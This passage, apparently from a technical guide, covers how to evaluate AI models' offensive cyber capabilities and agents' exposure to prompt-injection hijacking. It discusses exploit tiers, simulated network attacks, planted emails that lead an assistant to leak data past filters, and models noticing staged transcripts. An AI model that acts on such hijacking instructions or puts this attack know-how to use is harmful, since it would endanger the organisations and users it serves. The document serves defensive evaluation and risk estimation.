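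Even when limits on its actions stop a hijacked assistant from sending anything, it can still give the employee a false summary. Sequeira and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from what their defence is meant to stop. A tester who assumed the hijack had succeeded and then checked only outgoing mail would record a complete success for the design, even if the employee had just read a false claim that the supplier's bank details had changed.

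## Score partial progress in tests of attack capability

Evaluators also test AI models as attackers, to learn how much of a break-in they can carry out by themselves. Most models fail most long attacks, so a pass-or-fail score can stay at zero for years and then jump. Partial credit lets evaluators see whether models are getting closer in the meantime. On a simulated company network built by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, it showed models improving before one first completed the attack in April 2026, but it gave little idea of when that would happen.

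### Four ways to count progress

Guided subtasks, as in the early benchmark Cybench, have a serious limitation. They give the model a plan, whereas a real attacker has to work out what to try next. A model that completes every guided subtask has the necessary skills, but it might never have used them in the right order without help.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, use an ordered series of tiers and leave the planning to the model. The model receives a known bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixed it. It then tries to build a working exploit. Lee and Brumley check for 16 capabilities, which fall into five tiers:

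1. reaching the faulty code
2. triggering the bug, so that the faulty version behaves differently from the repaired one
3. controlling memory inside V8's own sandbox
4. reading or changing memory outside that sandbox, or learning where the program keeps things there
5. taking control of the program and running the attacker's code

A program checks for each capability and ignores the model's claims about what it has achieved. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it, then repeats the test with new numbers. A model keeps its credit for a capability even if its later attempts no longer show it, so it can develop the parts of an exploit separately. Credit for several parts therefore doesn't show that they work together.

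AISI counts the steps a model completes in attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model has to find the attack route itself, but AISI planted that route and gives the model access to the network at the start.

Irregular tests single skills and whole attacks separately. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks, and its CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra scored only modestly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on single skills, with 100% versus 94% on simulated network attacks, 100% versus 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% versus 51% on evading detection. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was more than double Sol's, at 59% versus 27%.

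An evaluator who looked only at the single-skill scores would have missed most of that improvement. Two of the three scores had little room to rise, and short tasks give a model little chance to show that it can recover from a mistake made hours earlier. AISI's results show a similar gap. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest single-skill tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. It finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts.

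### How much notice the step counts gave

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Later posts add results for newer models. These results use different token budgets (limits on how much text a model can process in a run), so they don't form a single curve.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
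|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Up to 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

With pass-or-fail scoring, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. But the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose almost sixfold over the same period, which showed that models were getting further into the network.

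The same figures were a poor guide to timing. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by about eight steps in 18 months. At that rate, it would have taken another four years to reach 32 steps, but Mythos Preview completed the attack about two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

The small budget explains part of the error. AISI found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and that the operator needed no special skill. An attacker who can afford the larger budget has no reason to stop at the smaller one. The results at 100 million tokens were therefore more relevant to the danger, but there were too few to show a long trend, and AISI never ran GPT-4o with more than 10 million.

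The best single run gave a better hint. One run among those seven models completed 22 steps, which was Mythos Preview's average soon afterwards. This may be a coincidence, but unlike an average, a best run at least shows how far a model can get when things go well.

Complete attacks can also become common quite suddenly, because small gains in reliability compound over a long chain. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 95% success rate per step would finish a 32-step attack in 19% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. The rise from three to six completions between the two Mythos checkpoints could be chance, since each made only ten attempts. But the later checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

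The step counts showed that models were improving more than a year before the first complete attack, but the average reached half the steps only about two months before it. The counts also don't show how models would perform on defended networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the ranges had no active defenders and that models weren't penalized for setting off alerts, so a model could complete all 32 steps even if a competent security team would have noticed it early in the attack.

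### A ceiling that lasted less than four months

ExploitBench seemed to show a much firmer limit. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Each model had three runs at each of 41 bugs, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. The table counts the bugs on which a model reached each stage in at least one run. It omits five weaker public models, none of which got outside the sandbox.

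| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Bug triggered | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's code runs | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public models often gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never got out. Only GPT-5.5 did, on two bugs. On one of them it also ran its own code, but only when Lee and Brumley used it through OpenAI's coding tool. They concluded that the public models were limited more by their reasoning than by the number of turns, because many runs stalled well before the 300-turn limit.

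That argument assumes that a model stops when it has reached the limit of its ability. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this assumption by running two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with up to 2,000 turns. When the models could decide when to stop, they gave up early in more than 90% of runs. When the software told them to keep going and had them summarise their progress whenever they ran short of space, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 capabilities and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4.

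Models sometimes declared a capability impossible and then achieved it later in the same run. This happened after 11% of such declarations by DeepSeek and 14% by MiMo. Kang and his co-authors then changed the summaries to present these declarations as unproven conclusions, and restarted a model from its summary when it kept trying to stop. On the easier half of the bugs, MiMo's coverage of the 16 capabilities reached 67.0%, compared with 32.4% when it stopped by itself.

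These results weaken the case for a limit on reasoning and show that evaluators shouldn't treat the point where a model gives up as the most it can do. But they don't show that persistence is enough, since DeepSeek gained almost nothing after 500 turns and gained less on the harder bugs.

Lee and Brumley published their results in May 2026. Less than four months later, by the start of September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra, above the public models' ceiling.

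There had been good reason to expect this. Mythos Preview had already run its own code on 18 bugs under the same conditions, so the task was possible, and Lee and Brumley described its lead as an indicator of what public models would soon be able to do. When every model stalls at the same tier, evaluators can't tell whether the tier is very hard or the test is broken, but if even one model gets past it, they know the tier can be passed.

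The score of 100% also needs careful interpretation, because Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have seen the original bugs before, which could account for much of the difference, but the newer bugs may also be harder. The two scores alone can't separate these explanations.

Even the top tier covers only the middle of an attack. The model is given the bug, so it doesn't have to find one. After running code in V8, an attacker would still have to escape Chrome's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of turning an exploit into a usable weapon and making it reliable on machines whose exact software is unknown. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

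### Zero Energy and an accidental granted step

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, which it expected to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit a path through a network that has passed a security design review. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of its protections, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. The company's corporate, management and research systems have separate sets of Windows accounts. AISI instructed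 the models only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

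AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and break into its outward-facing machines first. But a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step, because they could make their connections look as if they came from inside and reach protected internal systems directly. They still had no login details. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers this in effect a position of assumed compromise.

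The result is still strong evidence about the rest of the attack. Starting with internal access but no password, both Astra models found routes that nobody had planted and took control of the research systems in every completed run. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier ranges. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably still holds, since the error should have helped all three models.

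The result doesn't show that either model could have got in from outside. It also doesn't show that they could have avoided detection, because no security staff or AI system was responding to alerts. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.

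Some conditions made the attack harder than it might be in practice. The models had no internet access or human help, and better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for what the models can do in a similar position. But the success rate is not a floor for attacks on real companies, because many of those attacks would begin outside the network and face people who respond. AISI also says the result supports OpenAI's Critical designation. The missing entry step matters for that claim because one of the designation's conditions is an end-to-end attack.

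AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, makes a similar comparison by scoring how many stages of an attack a model completes with and without login details. If a model does much worse from outside than from inside, entry is a major obstacle for it. If it does about equally well from both, the error in Zero Energy probably made little difference.

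The difference between the two results won't fully isolate the entry step. A model that breaks in from outside will have used part of its budget, and it may have set off alerts or found passwords that a model placed inside would lack. To make the inside test more realistic, AISI could copy the handover state from runs in which a model broke in. It could also check the logs of existing runs to see which ones used the router error and how much of the network they reached through it.

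Zero Energy also shows why counting steps can be impractical. If a network has no planned route, nobody can list the steps in advance, and two successful attacks may have few in common. An evaluator can still give partial credit for positions that any route is likely to pass through, such as a first working login or control of the corporate systems. A zero for GPT-5.6 Sol would be more useful with that information, because a model that reached the research systems is much closer to succeeding than one that never obtained a password.

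### Steps are not equal units

The best run in AISI's early tests of The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The completed steps averaged about 16 minutes of expert time, and the remaining ten averaged 48. The step count alone would make the model seem much closer to finishing than it was.

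Weighting steps by the hours they take a human seems like an improvement, but those hours are uncertain too. In its April post, AISI estimated that the whole attack would take 20 hours. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI model, which may quickly finish something that takes an expert all day and then get stuck on something simple. Irregular grouped its tests on real systems by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard but 30% of those labelled Medium. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard ones.

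A bottleneck step, one that holds up most attempts, can decide a model's score regardless of how well the model would do on later steps. For example, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part. Its low score was therefore very weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. To find out, AISI could have skipped the office part and started the model at the industrial systems.

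When a model gets past a bottleneck, its score can rise by much more than one step, because it may already be able to do several of the later steps. This is one way a model with a stable score can come to complete a whole attack with little warning. Evaluators can look for this hidden ability by granting the model every step through the one where it usually stops, then testing it on the rest.

The V8 sandbox was a bottleneck even for Mythos Preview, the strongest model on ExploitBench. By Lee and Brumley's counts, it gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but failed to get out on 14 of them. Of the 21 bugs on which it got out, it failed to run its own code on only three. Lee and Brumley write that the model moved from controlling memory inside the sandbox to reaching memory outside it almost every time, but this describes only the bugs on which it got out.

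Logs like these reveal a bottleneck after a model has tried the attack, but Google DeepMind has a method for choosing likely bottlenecks beforehand. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware, from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of other incidents. They then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers, using detailed timelines of past breaches and experts' estimates of how demanding each stage was relative to the others in historical cases.

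Attackers gain little when AI helps with a stage they already find easy. But if it does the work of a rare specialist at a hard stage, many more people may be able to carry out the attack. Testing the hard stage is therefore more informative than testing the easy one. Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 hacking challenges to match the bottlenecks they had found, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11.

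The method's weakness is that it relies on costs to human attackers, which the paper describes as subjective and dependent on context. A stage that is expensive for people may be easy for a model. The bottleneck can also move as models improve. In 2025, Gemini did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, succeeding about 6% of the time, and best at tasks such as avoiding detection, at 40%. In Irregular's tests a year later, Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% on evasion. The tasks differed, so the exact changes mean little, but an evaluator who still treated exploitation as the main obstacle would be testing the wrong stage.

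If evasion is now the harder step, ranges without active defenders may omit the main bottleneck, because a model can complete them even if its activity would be easy to detect. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also recommends that tests include defenders who respond.

### What to report

Readers can rarely judge a partial result from an average alone. An evaluator can make the average much more useful by reporting five things with it.

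- The distribution of stopping points. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April included three complete attacks of 32 steps, so the other seven runs must have averaged only about 18. They may all have stopped at one difficult step or at many different ones, and the average can't show which.
- Any hints or other help. Lee and Brumley ran a separate version of their test in which the software reminded models to submit their work and to keep going. The reminders raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini's from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mixing the two versions would have made the models impossible to compare. Evaluators should also reset the system between runs, because RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what an earlier model had left behind.
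- The budget and what ended each run. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on cost would penalise expensive models and a limit on time would penalise slow services. Other limits can be reasonable, but results with different ones should not share a curve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have stopped most of its successful attacks, and perhaps all of them. A run that used up its budget also means something different from one in which the model gave up.
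- Which defences were on. Irregular reports that Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser and used it to run code, but also that the test had the browser's content sandbox switched off. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed another exploit to take over the browser completely.
- The number of complete attacks out of the number attempted, even if it is zero. Runs that a technical fault cut short should appear separately, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

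In an invented test of a 32-step attack, a model makes ten attempts with 100 million tokens each and no hints. Detection software is running, but nobody responds to its alerts. The model finishes three times, stops five times at step 18, where it needs an administrator's password, and runs out of tokens twice, after steps 25 and 27. Its average is 23.8 steps, although no run stopped at 23 or 24. The next test should give the model the password at the start, because five of the seven failures came at step 18 and nobody knows how far those runs would have gone with it.

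## Combine results for separate steps into an estimate for the whole chain

In the invented 32-step test, the model got past step 18 in five of its ten attempts and finished in three. Suppose the evaluator now gives it the administrator's password at step 18, and it finishes in eight of ten new attempts. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%, which is more than the 30% it achieved in the full test. The 80% was measured under easier conditions, because a model that starts at step 18 still has its whole token budget, whereas two of the original attempts ran out of tokens near the end.

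### Every rate must be conditional

The earlier formula for the email assistant, the product of its conditional success rates, comes from the chain rule of probability. For four steps, the rule is

P(1, 2, 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where the bar means "given". The rule always holds, even if the steps influence one another. Evaluators go wrong when they fill in a factor with a rate from some other situation.

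For the email assistant, suppose the attacker can always plant the email, the search retrieves it 20% of the time, the assistant obeys 30% of the planted emails it retrieves, and half of the resulting messages get past the outgoing filter. The whole attack succeeds in 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of attempts. An attacker who tunes the email so that the search finds it 95% of the time raises this to 14.3%, if the other rates stay the same. Tuning often changes those rates, which is partly why multiplying the rates failed in the shopping experiment by Yin and colleagues.

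A step can also become harder because it belongs to a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two openly available reasoning models on the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower in the version with twice as many steps. The largest part of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. An obedience rate measured with one message in the email assistant's context may therefore not hold when there are forty.

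Some analysts extrapolate from short tasks to long ones instead of estimating each step separately. As Zhao recounts, Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted the data on AI agents well. On that model, an agent that finishes one-hour tasks half the time would finish two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data can't distinguish the two explanations, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as tasks whose risk falls. So evaluators can't get the rates for the steps inside one attack from a curve of success against task length.

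### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 25 attempts, the 3% becomes about 53%, and the 14.3% becomes about 98%.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the attack always works against 3% of companies and never works against the rest. One attempt still succeeds 3% of the time on average, but 24 more attempts against the same company add nothing. In an intermediate case, 10% of companies have a weak setup against which each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the others are immune. A single attempt again succeeds 3% of the time on average, but at least one of 25 attempts succeeds against almost exactly 10% of companies.

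A January 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how large the shortfall can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo to attack agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks had five goals, such as running a malicious script or sending out a login code. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, but the average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%. Some of the attacks evidently had very little chance of working, even when repeated.

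CAISI gained much more by changing the attack. It worked with AISI to develop new attacks on some of the user tasks and test them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. A real attacker with 25 tries would probably vary them, so sending the same email 25 times is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

The same clustering appears in ordinary tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs agents several times on each task. Zhao cites an analysis in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of these sets of runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

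Evaluators can easily check for this by running every scenario at least twice. If the assistant obeys in 30% of single runs and all the scenarios are equally hard, it should obey in both runs for 9% of scenarios. If each scenario always turns out the same way, it will obey in both runs for 30% of them. The closer the result is to 30%, the less an attacker gains by repeating the same attack.

### Build the handover state

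A tester who sets up the handover state by hand will probably get part of it wrong, which can bias the success rates for later steps in either direction. Later steps look too easy if the attacker starts with a full budget, clean logs and a tidy map of the network. They look too hard if the setup omits information a real attacker would have picked up along the way, such as the login details that the models in Zero Energy lacked.

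Models complete fewer steps when they have a smaller remaining budget, as on The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that limits on computing power can also change how fast AI seems to be advancing. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents, treats each milestone as a fresh start, but says this is only approximate when resources or time limits carry over.

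A language model also carries its transcript from step to step, including its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their context contains earlier errors of their own. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance, so testing a step with a clean transcript could overestimate how well a model would do if it had reached that step with mistakes in its context. This may matter less for models that reason before they answer. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the earlier paper found that this reasoning removed the effect, but inserted text can still make a model lose track of a running count.

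The tested model may notice that someone else wrote part of its transcript. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could distinguish original assistant turns from replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models rarely revealed this ability when they were only continuing the conversation, so a model's silence doesn't show that it was fooled. A model that recognises a staged start might behave more cautiously or less cautiously than it would in a real attack.

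An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with a checklist.

1. Use a state that a real run reached, if there is one. Otherwise, have a person perform the earlier steps with the attacker's tools and save the result.
2. Give the attacker the access those steps would have produced, with its limits, such as a login that expires after an hour.
3. Pass on what the attacker would have learned, including wrong guesses and dead ends.
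4. Leave the traces in place. If the earlier steps would have set off an alert, the defenders should already have it.
5. Subtract the time, tokens and money already spent. If nobody knows how much that would be, test once with a full budget and once with a small one.
6. Let the model continue from its own transcript where possible, and not from one by a person or another model.
7. Ask separate copies of the model whether anything about the start looks staged.
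8. Run some complete attacks too, and compare the later steps from real and staged starts.

The last check matters most, because it can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for.

### Restart from states that runs actually reached

Multilevel splitting is a statistical method for estimating the chance of a rare event. It divides the path to the event into levels and restarts from states that earlier runs reached, which avoids invented starting points. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

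With the email assistant, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Run 200 attacks from the real start. The search retrieves the planted email in 40 of them, and the tester saves the complete state of each.
2. Start 200 new runs from copies of those 40 states. The assistant obeys in 60, and the tester saves these states too.
3. Start 200 more runs from copies of those 60 states. The contract gets past the filter in 100.

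The estimate is 40/200 × 60/200 × 100/200, or 3%. If the tester had run 200 complete attacks, only about 12 would have reached the filter, and about six would have succeeded. Splitting tests the filter 200 times, using messages the assistant wrote after reading emails the search found.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version that sets its own levels. It scores each sample by how close it is to the event, discards the low-scoring samples, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly before the next round. Parulekar and Liu used it to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word fragment, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The ideal form of this method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, but their version loses that guarantee because it has to approximate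 the model's usual internal states.

Splitting also has limits. A tester can copy a simulated mailbox but not a security team that remembers the last alert. The method also needs enough survivors at every level, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate badly wrong. If the search finds only two of the 200 planted emails, every later run shares the peculiarities of those two. If it finds none, the tester has nothing to copy and must grant the step after all.

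An open-ended failure lacks the ready-made levels of an attack with known steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why good levels are hard to define for language models. A useful score must show how close an unfinished run is to the failure. The ideal score would be the probability that the run eventually fails, but a tester who could calculate that at the start would already have the answer. Training another model to predict it requires examples of the failure, which the tester lacks. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to derive the intermediate levels from data to estimate how often attempts to get past models' refusals would succeed across a fleet.

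Yang and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method doesn't use levels. In the setting where they could best verify the answers, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But they tested only two small models, and the method measures chance failures on a fixed input, not failures caused by an attacker who chooses the input.

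### How milestone estimates did on AI agents

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate how often an AI agent would complete a task that it almost always fails. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimates from both with the agents' actual success rates.

The milestone method divides the task into ordered subtasks, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Phuong's team created the starting points from correct solutions written by people. Højmark's team normally used the agent's own successful runs, which is closer to splitting. They chose ten tasks, mostly for GPT-4o, whose steps depended heavily on one another, and ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone.

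Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone method reduces variance, so its estimates differ less from one set of tests to the next. In the email assistant example, with a true rate of 3%, an estimate from 100 complete attacks has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Testing each of the three uncertain steps 100 times reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points. This takes more tests, but each one is shorter.

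The estimates' accuracy depended on what counted as success. Højmark's team first counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Under that definition, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When the team counted every run with a correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

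The gap arose because agents could succeed by completing subtasks in a different order or by skipping a milestone, and the method gave these routes zero probability. The tasks were unusually sequential, so Højmark and colleagues expect a larger bias in realistic work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could start in several places.

An attack estimate with this bias can't support a safety claim if a missed route, such as the calendar invitation, also leads to the contract.

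The second method, expert best-of-N, is for agents that can't get past a milestone at all. At each step, the agent produces N possible next actions, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable, using the probabilities the model assigned. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

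These factors lower the estimate even when the steps are easy. If an agent would get each of ten steps right almost every time, the expert would always choose the first option, but the estimate would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In Højmark's tests, the method underestimated success on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. The expert's choices can still show what an agent is nearly able to do, but evaluators shouldn't turn them into a probability this way.

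In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues revisited the milestone method and asked what a complete set of failures proves. In one of Phuong's four-milestone tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. How reassuring this is depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. A more exact calculation raises the number of attempts to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the results support the same claim for only ten attempts.

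The difference is just as large for attackers who sometimes succeed. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and the attacker can make 50 tries in total, each at a single step. The chance of finishing is about 75% if the attacker keeps their progress after a failure, but below 0.5% if every failure means starting again. If a filter blocks a planted email, the attacker probably has to send another one, but an intruder with a stolen password can often keep it and try something else.

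Both Gemini calculations rely on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires that the success rate measured from a prepared start is at least as high as the rate in deployment, whatever has happened before. Milestone tests don't check this assumption, and it can fail when the steps' outcomes share a cause. Suppose a hidden weakness makes every step succeed in 10% of campaigns, and every step fails in the other 90%. Separate tests of two steps would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1% for both steps together, but the true rate is 10%.

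### The multiple-stage fallacy

People also multiply step probabilities that nobody has measured. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

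Yudkowsky identified three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of separate stages. They forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, or fail to imagine how much they would have learned from those successes. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. For example, ten stages at 70% each give a total probability of less than 3%.

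The first error is easy to make when attackers vary in ability. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and completes any step 90% of the time, while the rest manage 10%. The average rate for a single step is 18%, and multiplying it over four steps gives about 0.1%. The true figure is 6.6%, the product of the conditional rates 18%, 50%, 82% and 89%. These rates rise because most unskilled attackers fail early, so nearly everyone who reaches the last step is skilled. Someone who considers the fourth step difficult would probably guess well below 89%.

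Yudkowsky's other main example was Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes, but he still thought the approach was a good one because it makes people think through the steps. He also pointed out that businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the word "fallacy" lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake in it.

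Kaufman's business example works because a company can count how many people reach each page and how many of those continue. As in splitting, these are conditional rates from the real population. Yudkowsky's warning applies mainly to guesses. A table of experts' opinions on ten steps of a cyberattack deserves much less trust than measured rates for four steps, even if both produce the same number. But measurement doesn't remove the second error, since the milestone method still missed routes.

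### Attackers who adapt

Even accurate rates can mislead if the attacker reacts to the defence. Security analysts have argued about this since the US Department of Homeland Security began to rank terrorism risks with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm.

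Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors and that the numbers are subjective. Correlation matters because attackers look for weak targets. Suppose half of all companies have filters that miss 90% of attacks, and the other half have filters that miss 10%. Attackers go after 18% of the weak companies and 2% of the strong ones. Multiplying the average threat (10%) by the average vulnerability (50%) gives a 5% chance of a successful attack, but the true average is 8.2%.

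Cox's deeper objection was that a defender can't treat the choices of an intelligent opponent like the failure rate of a machine. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example. A terrorist can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

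The defender can't choose well between the heavy and light defences without considering what the attacker might learn. If the attacker simply chooses B, which is more likely to work, defending heavily against B saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for the light defence. If the attacker can first find out whether B would succeed, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, the heavy defence still saves 540,000, but the light defence saves 576,000. The starting probabilities are the same in both cases.

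The estimate also changes if the attacker can wait. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. A company that measures its outgoing filter on ordinary days may find that it stops half of all leaks, but that rate doesn't apply to an attacker who waits for the night when the filter is down for maintenance.

Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. A simple version for the email assistant might compare two routes, with a 14.3% chance of theft by email and a 5% chance through calendar invitations. Suppose a better mail filter cuts the chance of theft by email to 1.4%. Someone who looks only at that route will report a 90% reduction in risk. But an attacker can switch to invitations, so the chance of theft falls only from 14.3%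 to 5%, a reduction of about 65%.

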